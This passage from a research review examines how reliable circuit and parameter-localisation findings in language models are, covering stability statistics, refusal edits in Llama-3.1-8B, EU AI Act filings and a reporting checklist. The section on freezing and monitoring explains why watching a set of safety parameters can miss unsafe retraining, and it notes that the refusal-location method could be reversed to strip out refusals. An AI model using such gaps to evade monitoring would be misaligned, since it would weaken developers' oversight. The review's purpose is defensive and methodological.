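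Suppose two circuits each get 60 of 100 prompts right, and their successes are unrelated. We would expect both to be right on 36 prompts and both to be wrong on 16, so they would agree on 52 by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond this level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement on all 100 prompts would give a kappa of 1, and agreement on 52 would give 0. Mahale reports a kappa of 0.0146, which corresponds to a chance agreement of about 59.7%. Knowing that one circuit got a prompt right is therefore almost no help in predicting whether another did, which should not be the case if the circuits carried out the same computation.

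These results don't show that GPT-2 small contains thousands of different mechanisms for the task. A third of the surviving circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits averaged 51% accuracy, about chance for a choice between two names. Two circuits performing at chance will succeed on unrelated sets of prompts even if neither contains a mechanism for the task. The largest circuits averaged about 95% accuracy and agreed on 92% of prompts. Their kappa was also low, but only because they made their few mistakes on different prompts. For some purposes, these circuits could be treated as interchangeable.

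Some of the disagreement may come from the metrics, which measure different properties. Sufficiency measures how well a circuit does the task alone, and comprehensiveness measures the damage from removing it. Removing a circuit can do a lot of damage even if the circuit can't do the task alone. The threshold removed 78% of the specifications that used sufficiency but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

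The study also covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026. The results are strong evidence that an unqualified statement about this circuit would be unreliable, but the flip rate for a large model could be higher or lower.

### A circuit as a statistical estimate

Analysts disagree partly because they study limited samples of prompts. Méloux and colleagues examined this problem by resampling their data. When they computed the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they used a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

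Bootstrapping draws prompts with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Across three models and three tasks, circuits from different bootstrap samples had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in the much smaller GPT-2 small.

Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. For the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, two settings of the same method gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections. Each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, but they shared only three connections (a reported overlap of 0.086). Some overlaps on IOI were just as low, but the circuits there disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so those overlaps reflect a failed search rather than several good explanations.

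Méloux and colleagues point out that this kind of instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since more prompts or better approximations might make the circuits converge.

Studies disagree about how much the wording of prompts matters. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between some groups of sentence templates. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts. An average circuit may therefore look stable but describe some prompts badly.

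A bad score on one prompt can also be misleading. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, so it can become extreme when the full model's effect is tiny. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the ratio is 21 instead of the ideal 1, although the effects differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues traced most of the extreme scores in their experiments to this division rather than to missing connections.

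### Four claims of different strength

People can mean at least four things when they say that they have found the parts responsible for a behaviour.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This edit works | The behaviour changes on fresh prompts, by a reliable judge, and the side effects are known |
| These rows matter beyond chance | Random rows at the same depths, and equally unimportant for language, don't have the same effect |
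| This set is necessary | The behaviour stops without the set, including when realistic values replace its outputs |
| This is the only mechanism | Determined searches for an alternative fail, under tests chosen in advance |

For hate and crime, there is good evidence that both edits to Llama-3.1-8B work, apart from the doubts about the judge and the tuning on test prompts. But they work only in a narrow sense, since the edited models also refused most of the safe prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and lost much of their arithmetic ability.

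The claim that the rows matter beyond chance is well supported for LRP on this model. It is less well supported for IG, and for both methods on the other three models, where Eswar and colleagues ran no layer-matched control.

Whether a set of rows is necessary depends on which behaviour we mean. LRP's rows are not necessary for refusal in general, because the model refused more without them. But on prompts where the edit turned an answer into a refusal, the model needed something in LRP's set to comply. The same is true of IG's set. Two different sets can both be necessary, so evidence of necessity would not show that either set is unique. It also wouldn't show that each row in the set is needed. Zeroing only LRP's top 0.5% of rows raised refusal on hate prompts.

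The refusal result shows that LRP's rows are not the only ones that can produce this effect, since IG's edit did just as well with a quarter as many rows. It doesn't show whether both edits depend on the rows they share or whether different rows serve the same function. Yavuz describes a successful edit to a group of neurons as an existence proof. It shows that one sufficient intervention exists, but it doesn't establish which mechanism is necessary.

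### Freezing or monitoring one set

Suppose a developer finds the parameters that seem to produce refusals and freezes them before training the model for a new purpose. In the two-part toy model, this means freezing part R, which adds 5 points for refusing a blatantly harmful request. If the new training raises part C's points for compliance from 3 to 6, the model complies even though R has not changed. Freezing can therefore fail even when refusal has a single source. If refusal has several sources and the developer has found only one, training can also weaken the others.

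Monitoring has the same weakness. If a developer compares a set of safety rows before and after each update and finds no changes, the model may still have become less safe, because changes to other parameters could alter refusal. It is also unclear which rows to watch, since published "safety regions" varied so much with the dataset used to find them.

Finding one set of parameters that works shows that a change is possible, but a guarantee of safety has to cover every such set, because an attacker would need only one. Eswar and colleagues note that someone could reverse their method to remove refusal, and they withhold any code built for that purpose. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), it is largely unsolved whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms, even when the weights are public.

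An intervention can also have the wrong effect on a new prompt. Wu and colleagues used one sentence to find a circuit that should have made plural verbs more likely. When they intervened on the circuit in another sentence, singular verbs became more likely.

Partial protection can still be worthwhile. Qi and colleagues kept a model almost as safe as before by training only the 10% of weights that mattered least for safety. In effect, they froze the other 90%, which is much safer than freezing a small set and hoping it contains everything important. Developers can also watch a set of weights for changes. A change is a reason to test the model more thoroughly, but even if nothing changes, they should still run the usual tests on harmful and harmless prompts.

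### Filing an explanation under the EU AI Act

The Act's documentation duties apply to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on how people use it or on the product that contains it, so a chatbot's refusals wouldn't normally put it in this category. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended schedule in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

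The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures that help organisations using the system interpret its outputs. It doesn't mention circuits or require providers to say where in a network a behaviour is located. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, which the organisation that used the system must provide.

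*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) reports that, according to official guidance, the Act doesn't clearly address how much transparency it requires. Mahale therefore tested a kind of evidence that providers might choose to file but that the law doesn't require.

A provider who did file it could easily mislead a regulator unintentionally. Suppose the filing names the third of Llama-3.1-8B's layers that contains the most top-ranked rows for hate. That is the middle third if the provider uses LRP (47% of the rows) and the first third if it uses IG (40%). Either filing would correctly report its method's ranking but would not be a reliable statement about the model.

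Often there would be no second analyst to notice. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, as it stood before the July 2026 amendments, providers assess most Annex III uses without an outside body.

Mahale proposes a rule for such filings. The provider runs every defensible version of the analysis and finds the share that supports the most common statement. With a tolerance of 20%, that share must be at least 80%. The GPT-2 statements reached 41.1%, and even the simplest version, which gave an affected person one of only two possible statements, reached 72.9%.

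The rule spares a regulator from deciding which method is right. But it encourages vague statements, since one that fits every possible circuit always passes. Providers could also raise the share by listing many near-copies of one method, so someone else should choose the list. And a statement can pass because all the methods make the same mistake.

Providers can meet much of the need without locating a mechanism. They can describe what they designed the system to do and how they tested it. To explain a loan decision, they can directly test the role of details in the application by changing them and seeing whether the outcome changes. Circuit evidence can still help if providers state in the filing which methods produced it and how often their results matched.

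### What researchers should report

The proposed reporting rules cover different weaknesses, and none is enough alone.

Eswar and colleagues recommend reporting whether the edit is sufficient, whether it is specific to the chosen rows, how much it harms other abilities, and whether it works on other model architectures. These checks show that an edit has an effect, but an edit could pass all four even if nobody had looked for another set of parameters that installs the same behaviour.

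Méloux and colleagues want researchers to repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard overlap is above 0.8. At an overlap of 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their connections. However, stability can't replace a test of the effect. In the row experiments, the poor selections by Wanda (0.98) and mean activation (0.93) would have passed this threshold, while the better ones by IG (0.76) and LRP (0.64) would have failed.

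Yavuz asks for a content-matched control, the sizes of the subsets that can change the answer, and the model's original margin. These show whether the parts carry relevant information and whether the model was already close to changing its answer. Of the proposals, only Mahale's rule measures how much the written conclusion depends on the analyst.

A combined checklist would look like this:

1. State the behaviour and the claim: a working edit, an effect beyond chance, necessity or uniqueness.
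2. Before running the analysis, list the settings that would have been equally defensible, and fix the rule that turns results into a written conclusion.
3. Repeat the selection on at least 100 resamples of the prompts and on reworded prompts. Report the overlap next to the overlap expected by chance.
4. Repeat it with a different attribution method, and compare the overlap between methods with each method's overlap with itself.
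5. Test the selected set on fresh prompts against matched random sets, and against replacement values from similar prompts.
6. Report the original margin and the smallest subsets that have the effect.
7. Test the parts that the methods share separately from the parts that only one of them selects.
8. Measure the side effects, including refusals of safe requests, and repeat the experiment on another model family.
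9. Give raw effects as well as ratios, and report crashed runs and empty results for each setting.
10. Report the share of the analyses that support the written conclusion.

A claim to have found "the mechanism" requires every check on the list, including the search for other sets of parameters that produce the same behaviour. A developer who only wants a working edit can skip that search, but still needs to run the controls, test the edit on fresh prompts and check for side effects.
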